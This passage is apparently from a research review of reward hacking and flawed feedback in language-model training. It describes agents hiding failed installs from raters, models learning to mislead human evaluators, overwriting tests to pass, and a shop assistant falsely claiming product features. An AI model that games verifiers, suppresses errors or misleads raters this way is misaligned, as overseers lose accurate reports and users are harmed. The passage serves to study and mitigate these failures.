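At −1.5, the rejected responses are on the same side as the correct ones, so training that moves the model away from rejected responses also moves it away from correct ones. Something similar could happen to the repair agent if its honest failures are careful edits that don't quite work. These edits may look more like real repairs than false reports do, in which case punishing them would discourage real repairs too.

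In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", as well as the one that accepted any answer containing "python". Models learned to start with "Certainly" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy stopped improving early but didn't collapse. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, measuring how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common and went with bad answers, and plateaued when it was common and went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers mostly disappeared.

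By comparison, the verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the models would turn out. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first than when it accepted near misses on both sides. Yet the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward steadily pushed their answers in one direction, either too high or too low.

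### Planted errors and natural ones

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to turn six digits into a twelve-digit answer according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong, so the verifier accepted copied hints even though they were incorrect. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed the model examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

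Over 20 rounds of ordinary training, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Both rates moved in the same directions in all five runs, and in five more that started from a different mix of examples. The researchers had planted the shortcut, as in the "python" experiment, and here they had also taught the model to use it, so the result is only weak evidence of how often such a decline happens.

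Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. Zhang trained three small models on 250 short Python tasks from a public collection, using the roughly three tests that come with each task. For comparison, Zhang also trained the same models with about a hundred other tests per task. Accepted errors were programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In the main model, they made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The share stayed flat or fell in the other two models, and it did not grow in a run twice as long.

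Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs from the main model under written rules and judged that 47.57 percent contained real errors. Most of the others reflected problems such as faulty extra tests or unclear task requirements. After training, the model rewarded by the weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks than the one rewarded by the larger set.

The growth condition suggests why the two results differ. If errors and correct answers come from the same kind of attempt, *s*<sub>error</sub> and *s*<sub>correct</sub> are nearly equal, both terms are close to zero, and the error share hardly changes. This fits Zhang's accepted errors, which looked like honest attempts and were mistakes the untrained models already made. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. The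 errors in the digit task, however, shared one simple habit. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models might still find habits that these didn't.

Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted which tasks had accepted errors. In the main model, accepted errors later made up 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on those tasks and 2.1 percent on the others. This check is useful and takes little compute, but it requires better tests than those used for training, and its results may go out of date as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones.

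### Two truths, one record

Moya and colleagues prove that without better tests, developers can't in general find accepted errors by studying the training data, however closely. This is true even when the training record includes every prompt, response and verdict, the model's parameters and gradients, and anything a computer could calculate from them.

If training starts from the same model with the same random numbers, the digit task produces the same training record whether the designers care about only the last two digits, which makes every accepted answer correct, or all twelve, which makes many accepted answers errors. In both cases, the model gets the same prompt and gives the same response, and the verifier, which checks only the last two digits, gives the same reward. The training algorithm therefore makes the same update, so the models remain identical at every later step, however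 long training lasts.

An alarm based only on this record goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate in the world with errors equals its false-alarm rate in the world without them. More data from the same verifier can't change this.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any division of the accepted answers into correct and wrong, the reverse division is also possible. A guess about a particular answer that is right under one division is wrong under the other, so anyone guessing will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

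The same swap applies to attempts to fix the training. Any change that makes errors rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee, in both worlds, fewer errors without a loss of correct answers.

Training commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If that divergence is *K*, the probability of an accepted error can differ from its starting value by at most √(*K*/2). At *K* = 0.02, for example, it can change by no more than 10 percentage points. This limit is useful if the starting model makes few such errors, but the penalty can also keep a model from becoming more honest.

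### Pushing back with audits

An audit breaks the tie between possible worlds by revealing whether a particular accepted answer is correct, which rules out every world where the opposite is true. Moya and colleagues use audits to calculate how changing the model's parameters would affect the probability of an accepted error. They then add a correction to each training step to lower that probability.

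A simple correction can also make correct answers less likely, because correct answers and errors share parameters. The researchers therefore use projection, which removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate (the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error). If that total stays the same, lowering the probability of an accepted error raises the probability of a correct answer by the same amount.

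They prove that correctness rises and errors become rarer if the correction is stronger than the pressure towards errors from the reward. The proof assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model might produce and are always right. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the error share after time *t* satisfies

*q*(*t*) ≤ e<sup>−λκ*t*</sup> *q*(0) + (*D* / 4λκ)(1 − e<sup>−λκ*t*</sup>).

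Here λ is the correction strength that the developers choose, κ is a lower bound on how effectively the correction acts on errors, and *D* is the reward's maximum pressure towards errors. The initial error share fades exponentially, but some errors may remain under the guarantee if the pressure continues. A stronger correction lowers the limit on these remaining errors.

Developers can't audit everything in practice, but auditing a random sample still gives the right correction on average if they give each audited error extra weight to account for the errors they didn't check. With few audits, though, any single correction can be far off. The researchers tried this on the digit task, where 30.5 percent of answers were correct before reinforcement learning.

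| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct at the end, without projection | Correct at the end, with projection |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

The audits made a large difference. With projection, auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of only 72 audits per run. Projection mattered less than the theory might suggest. With full auditing, it raised correctness faster, to 85.0 percent after five rounds compared with 65.6 percent without it, but the simpler correction finished slightly higher at every audit rate.

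Random audits worked much better here than in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where faking continued despite the audits. One likely reason is that Moya and colleagues made each correction at least as large as the ordinary training step, so a few audited errors could outweigh a batch of misleading rewards. The digit task also had only one shortcut to unlearn.

Even a perfectly accurate monitor may not prevent reward hacking, depending on how developers use it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which such a monitor removed every reward hack from the training data, yet hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. A response counted as a hack only if it overwrote the test and did not otherwise solve the problem. Responses that overwrote the test but also solved the problem stayed in the data,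 as did other attempted hacks that didn't meet the definition. Training therefore continued to reinforce overwriting tests, and nothing penalized it.

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Where accuracy had reached a plateau, doing this on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the progress. Preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so their answers were good, but the trigger would still cause the faulty verifier to make mistakes if it were used again.

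### What else do developers know?

The impossibility proofs are correct, but their practical reach is limited because they assume that any division of accepted answers into right and wrong is possible, which is often false. In the digit task, the prompt tells the model to replace every digit, so anyone who reads it can rule out the possibility that only the last two matter. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on a particular task by using this kind of knowledge.

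Several methods detect rewarded errors by adding an assumption about what the errors look like, and they can fail if that assumption is wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking on programming problems, compares hidden tests, human review and language models that read the code. The language models were highly effective at spotting clear cases. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes measuring how much reasoning a model needs before its answer passes the verifier, on the assumption that a shortcut takes less effort than solving the problem. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups responses by the parameter changes they would cause, and people or programs then inspect examples from each group.

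A second source of feedback can help even when nobody knows what errors look like. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two places, each worth either 0 or 1, where at most one place gives corrupt readings. Suppose an agent can read each place's value only while standing there, and it reads 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 or both be 1, with one false reading. If the agent can read both values from each place, and gets 0 and 1 both times, the true values must be 0 and 1, because any others would require both places to be corrupt. More generally, if at most *k* places are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2*k* readings of the same value from different places gives the true value.

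Comparing sources of reward can reveal errors only if the sources fail in different ways. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves that no detector can reliably separate honest scores from inflated ones using the scores alone, and proposes scoring each answer a second time in a standard form. But the second score can expose only tricks that affect the two scores differently. Likewise, a second set of software tests doesn't help reveal a bug if it misses the same bug as the first.

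Without a second source, knowing that errors are rare may still help. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among all the high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest, a method called quantilization. They tested it on a grid with several good squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and earned an average true reward of about 0.01. Quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, although results varied widely between runs. The method works only while good options outnumber corrupt ones. If most of the repair agent's high-scoring attempts are already false reports, choosing among them at random will usually pick a false report.

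## What happens when the judge sees only part of the work?

Human raters have blind spots too, and an agent can learn to exploit them. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind introduced an early form of RLHF, which trained agents on people's choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair where the agent came closer to the goal. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

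Another simulated robot had to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

Similar failures have since appeared in other simulations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes one in which the rater couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model changed a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist looked complete.

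### Rating what is visible

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees part of the agent's work and infers the rest. Let *s* be everything that happened during an attempt, and let *G*(*s*) be its return, the total true reward. The rater sees only an observation *o*, such as a log, and assigns a probability *B*(*s*|*o*) to each course of events that could have produced it. To the rater, the attempt is worth the average return under those beliefs:

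*G*<sub>obs</sub> = the sum, over every possible *s*, of *B*(*s*|*o*) × *G*(*s*).

When comparing two logs, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher *G*<sub>obs</sub>, and does so more reliably as the gap grows. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it treats *G*<sub>obs</sub> as the true return and trains the agent to maximize it. More ratings don't help, because they all come from the same limited view. The model also assumes that the outcome already exists when the rater judges it, whereas *RLHS* (2025) studies consequences that come later.

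An attempt's overestimation error is how much better it looks to raters than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the best policy under the true reward. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than the best policy but it earns less true reward, in which case the agent is giving up real value to make a good impression.

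Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both with childhood chores in an interview, Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be taking a longer route through the living room so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see the broom. Emmons stressed that the definitions leave out what the agent thinks or intends, so behavior learned by trial and error can count as deceptive.

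Lang and colleagues prove that if ordinary RLHF favors a policy that isn't truly best, and wouldn't favor the best one, the policy it favors must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. On average, how good a policy looks minus how good it is equals raters' overestimation error minus their underestimation error. The RLHF policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

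A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would not misjudge it on average. The failures therefore depend on raters having wrong beliefs about what the work they can't see is usually like, given what they can see.

### A hidden error message

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running general computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and 10 more for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure. It can hide the failure by adding a short instruction that suppresses error messages but still lets a success appear in the log.

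Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that tries it openly gets either 11 points or −4, for an average of 3.5. If it suppresses errors, it gets either 11 or −5, for an average of 3. Trying openly is therefore the best policy.

After a hidden failure, however, the log mentions only the driver, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. A rater who thinks these explanations are equally likely values the log at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. Suppressing errors then seems to earn 11 or −2, for an average of 4.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to do it. A more suspicious rater would reverse that result:

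| Policy | True value | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

If a rater assigns probability *h* to a silent log hiding a failure, the rater values that log at 1 − 6*h*. This is higher than the −4 for an admitted failure whenever *h* is below 5/6. Admitting a failure therefore scores higher than hiding it only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than five times as likely as the innocent explanation.

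Making the judge more suspicious doesn't always help. If CUDA installs only 10 percent of the time, the best policy is to install the driver and stop, which earns 1 point. But at 90 percent suspicion, the judge values that policy at −4.4. The judge correctly values trying CUDA openly at −2.5, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, and it lowers the agent's true score by 3.5 points. Below 5/6 suspicion, the agent hides its errors instead, so RLHF never finds the best policy in this example.

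The researchers trained agents on this example with a simulated rater, and the agents switched from hiding to honesty where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how suspicious real raters are.

Filan suggested in the interview that overjustification might sometimes be desirable because it keeps developers informed about what their agents do. This seems right, since the definition accounts for how much providing the extra information hurts performance on the current task, but not for how much that information helps developers build the next agent.

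### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could use that knowledge to interpret the ratings. In Lang and Forré's example, a rater approves of the hovering robot hand because it seems to be holding the ball. Developers who know this can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and reward real grasping.

Lang and colleagues give another example of this. An agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and then tries to add NumPy, a mathematics library worth 5 more. If the attempt fails, the agent loses 1 point and an error appears in the log. If it succeeds, no message appears unless the agent asked for a detailed log, in which case the message annoys the rater and the agent loses 1 point. If NumPy installs half the time, the agent averages 3 points by trying without the detailed log and 2.5 by trying with it, and gets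 1 by stopping after Python.

A rater who is 90 percent sure that silence means success values a silent log at 5.5, so the agent learns to stop after Python and take credit for NumPy. If the rater is only 10 percent sure, the value drops to 1.5 and the agent learns to produce the annoying log. The quiet attempt never looks best, because stopping produces the same silent log without risking an error message. Building the rater's beliefs into the training led the agent to make the quiet attempt in both cases.

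The CUDA example is harder to repair. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of those two successes from the ratings. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, adding 4 points to the success with errors suppressed and subtracting 4 from the other would leave every rating unchanged. But with those altered values, suppressing errors would be worth 5 on average, and trying the installation without suppressing them only 1.5. The learner could not determine which set of values is right from any number of comparisons.

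Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. In their notation it is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns true returns into the returns that raters expect and **Γ** turns rewards for single states into returns. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant, and small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

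The researchers tried the correction on four cases, two for each example, in which ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy. It fixed three of them but failed in the CUDA case with 50 percent suspicion, where the agent kept hiding errors. The other CUDA case also had some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the correction's success there to luck.

Applying this outside toy examples would require knowing what real raters believe. Lang and Forré doubt that people hold probabilities for every possible course of events, and suggest that people think in broader features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Nobody has a list of those features, so the researchers propose approximating them with the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

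Raters' beliefs can also change with what they are told. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behavior they preferred. Giving raters a better view therefore looks more dependable than modelling their beliefs, at least where it is practical, as it was with the white lines for the robot hand. Lang and colleagues also mention combining cheap ratings of partial views with a few expensive ratings of complete ones, which would work much like an audit.

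### An experiment with human raters

Raters may see the whole work but lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on a reward with similar weaknesses affects people's judgment. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained two versions of this model, one with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They trained the other model to write short programs. In a pilot study, raters had checked such programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the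 researchers imitated the raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers. They had three minutes for each and could read the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Each task had 250 questions.

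| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column gives the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the results.

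The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was clearer and passed 58.3 percent, but it failed the rater's first test.

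Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true outcome, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the weaker rewards. This suggests that the weaker rewards were the main cause of the larger increase. The comparison is cleaner for programming, where raters also got better at knowing how far to trust their own judgments. The question-answering model got no reward for its arguments, which were often so unconvincing that raters said they were unsure.

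A detector of deliberate deception was nearly perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had taught to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study that fixed its hypotheses in advance, still treats the experiment as the closest earlier result, and its plan was to interpret a failure of its own detector the same way.

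### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The model answering the questions saw only the passage's opening. Another language model compared that opening with the full text and judged it insufficient to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of the examples. The model being trained could therefore still learn to write convincing answers, though it could seldom learn to get them right.

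With the general reward model, the critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50.

The critics also tried cutting the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't fully explain the original decline, which the critics' summary blames on it entirely. The older model or its prompts must have contributed. The critics did not repeat the human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing.

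*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate a rater with no time to check a long article, and that popular training software often cuts texts short. They intended the reward to be flawed but did not intend the model to deceive people. This is a reasonable defense, but it narrows the conclusion. The original paper described its method as standard RLHF, and one commenter on the critique points out that other papers often cite the original as a natural example of misalignment. The question-answering results are better evidence of what happens when a reward can't depend on the facts.

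The programming results have held up better, mainly because nobody has rerun them. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward and the raters both relied on a few simple tests, so a model that learned to earn the reward could be expected to satisfy the raters too. The rise in rating errors from 31.3 to 45.7 percent is therefore plausible for that setup, but it doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF would mislead people.

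Later work supports the broader claim that approval and misleading language can rise together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On one of its test sets, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements. These counts don't measure how many people the responses would fool.

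## What changes when the outcome arrives late?

Sometimes the facts a rater needs don't exist yet, unlike in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the facts existed but the raters were short of time. Suppose the repair agent rewrites the code that stores an online shop's orders. The new code passes its tests in June, but the developers care about whether it will lose orders in the December rush.

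The developers can't wait until December to give the reward. Training runs in rounds, and each round starts from the model that the previous one produced, so 200 rounds with a six-month wait in each would take a century. They need a score in June, which means using a proxy reward. This could be a surrogate, such as how well the code handles a large number of artificial orders. It could also be a person's or a model's forecast of how December will go, or the shop owner's first impression.

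A late outcome is still much better than none. By January the shop will know about any lost orders, and if the developers recorded which version of the agent wrote the code, they can work out how misleading the June score was. Forecasts and business plans can also be checked later. But experts may still disagree after ten years about whether a research program was worth pursuing, and waiting won't reveal whether the agent ran a test that nobody logged. On tasks like these, the developers can never correct the substitute. In other cases, they may learn the outcome and still not know whether to blame the agent. If orders go missing in December, for example, the cause could be the agent's code or a change that somebody else made in September.

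### Rating advice before and after a purchase

*RLHS* tests what happens when training relies on first impressions. A language model works as a shop assistant for a customer who needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) in a television. The customer can buy one of three products or leave. The assistant has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.

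A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, the customer compared the conversations as soon as they ended. In another, called partial hindsight, the customer first decided what to buy and then saw a simulated consequence, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.

The researchers also calculated a true utility. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television is $1,438 scores 0.77.

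When the customer rated immediately, satisfaction climbed steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. When the customer rated with hindsight, both rose. These are the final results for one of the two models under PPO, which generates new answers as it trains, and DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | When the customer rated | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
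|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After seeing the consequence | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After seeing the consequence | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something unsuitable. On average, customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. The hindsight assistant's 0.18 is still low, and most of the improvement came from no longer harming customers.

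In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it. In another conversation, the first assistant recommended the cheapest television, at $1,010, as an 8K model, and the customer bought it. The assistant's table gave no resolution for that television.

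The same split appeared when the researchers replaced the shop with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training on the shop alone also affected scores on unrelated tests. On a test of spotting made-up answers, accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent after training on immediate ratings and was 58 percent after training with hindsight. Most of the other declines were smaller.

The researchers then tested two assistants with 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Among buyers, 64 percent of those who used the first assistant regretted their purchase, compared with 23 percent of those who used the second. The purchases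 were imaginary and covered only ten scenarios, but the gap is large, and the immediate ratings gave almost no sign of it.

### What simulated hindsight can't fix

A customer who rates immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, based on what the assistant has just said. The simulator predicts the outcome without using the conversation, so a false claim can't change its prediction. This is why even a poor simulator helped, with true utility under PPO still reaching 0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the consequences.

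*RLHS* concludes that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors. This is true of what the assistant says about a product, but the assistant also influences which product the customer buys. If the simulator always overrates one brand, the assistant could earn more reward by recommending it, without saying anything false.

Hindsight also has to reach far enough. *RLHS* discounts later rewards by a factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. If the rater sees *N* steps of correct consequences, the unseen remainder can shift the comparison between two policies by at most a fraction

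γ<sup>*N*+1</sup>

of the largest possible difference. At γ = 0.9, fifty steps leave less than half a percent. At γ = 0.99, where the distant future matters more, they leave 60 percent.

Partial hindsight also has a gap, because the customer learns only about the product they bought. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too. The customer bought a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain. The researchers also tried showing the customer everything, which should close this gap, but real customers seldom find out about the products they didn't buy.

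The shop is also an easy case of delay. A table already listed the facts about each television, so anyone who had it could have caught the false claim at once. Simulating the consequence took little more than looking up one feature. But nobody has a table of the orders that the shop's new code will lose in December, and *RLHS* acknowledges that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

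### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat

Medicine has a well-documented case of a surrogate that failed badly. After a heart attack, some people have extra, badly timed heartbeats known as ventricular arrhythmias. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that in people with heart disease, these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives.

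A portable recorder can show whether a drug suppresses extra heartbeats, but finding out whether the drug reduces deaths takes many patients and a long wait. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had run a trial of whether they reduced deaths.

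*Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first tried the drugs on each patient and used a heart recorder to check whether they suppressed the arrhythmia. They did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned the drug that had worked or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison therefore already counted as a success by the measure that had justified the drugs.

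*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial from the time, reports that the interim figures surprised the trial's safety board when it reviewed them on April 11, 1989. More than twice as many patients had died on encainide or flecainide as on placebo, and the researchers stopped both drugs. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 432 patients had received encainide and 323 flecainide, for an average of ten months.

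| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the interim figures | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |
| Deaths in the final figures | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |
| Final deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

The final death rates were 8.3 percent with the drugs and 3.5 percent without them. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The trial continued with moricizine, but the researchers stopped that part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports too many deaths from heart problems in the first two weeks on moricizine and little chance of a long-term benefit.

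### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Extra heartbeats can predict death without causing it. If a damaged heart produces both, a drug that removes the beats doesn't repair the damage. Even if the beats do some harm themselves, the drug may have other effects that the recorder doesn't measure. Suppose that suppressing the beats saves one patient in a hundred and the drug's other effects kill six. The theory behind the surrogate would be correct, but the drug would still cause five more deaths per hundred patients, which is about the gap in the trial. The one and the six are invented, since the researchers couldn't explain how the drugs killed people.

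Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

Watching the treated patients closely would not have exposed the problem. A later analysis found that patients whose arrhythmia was easy to suppress had a 41 percent lower rate of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose arrhythmia was hard to suppress. The rate was still 34 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and heart function. A doctor would have seen that patients who responded to the drug did better than those who didn't, and might well have credited the drug. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that the responders would have done even better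 without it.

Fleming and DeMets sum up the mistake as "A correlate does not a surrogate make." A surrogate can replace the true outcome only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome, including the effect of unexpected side effects. This is hard to show, and evidence for one treatment doesn't settle it for another. Fleming and DeMets report that across 50 trials of ways to lower cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and overall deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, the newer drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent.

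The recent review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial didn't study.

In a training run, each new policy is in effect a new treatment. Code that handles artificial orders well in June may so far have lost fewer real orders in December, but training on the artificial orders can break that link, as training on any fixed score can. The heart drugs were a mild case in this respect, because nobody had refined them through thousands of rounds of training against the recorder, yet the surrogate still failed.

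### Learning from forecasts of forecasts

An agent can also learn from its own forecasts. Many reinforcement learning systems keep a value estimate for each stage of a task, which is the total reward that the system expects from that point on. Instead of waiting for the end, training moves each estimate part of the way towards the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received + next estimate − old estimate).

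The learning rate α sets how far the earlier forecast moves toward the later one. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. It is reasonable because a later forecast usually draws on more information. For example, Friday's forecast of Saturday's weather is normally better than Monday's.

The trouble starts when the last forecast is wrong and nothing corrects it. Suppose a project has three stages, in which the agent designs a program, builds it and reports on it. The only reward comes months later, 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. These programs never work. But the agent starts with value estimates of 0.2 at the design stage, 0.4 at the build stage and 0.8 at the report stage, because a finished report looks convincing. With α = 0.5, and every estimate updated from the previous round's figures, the estimates change like this:

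| Round | Design | Build | Report | Real outcome used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | none yet |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 | none yet |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.80 | none yet |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0 |
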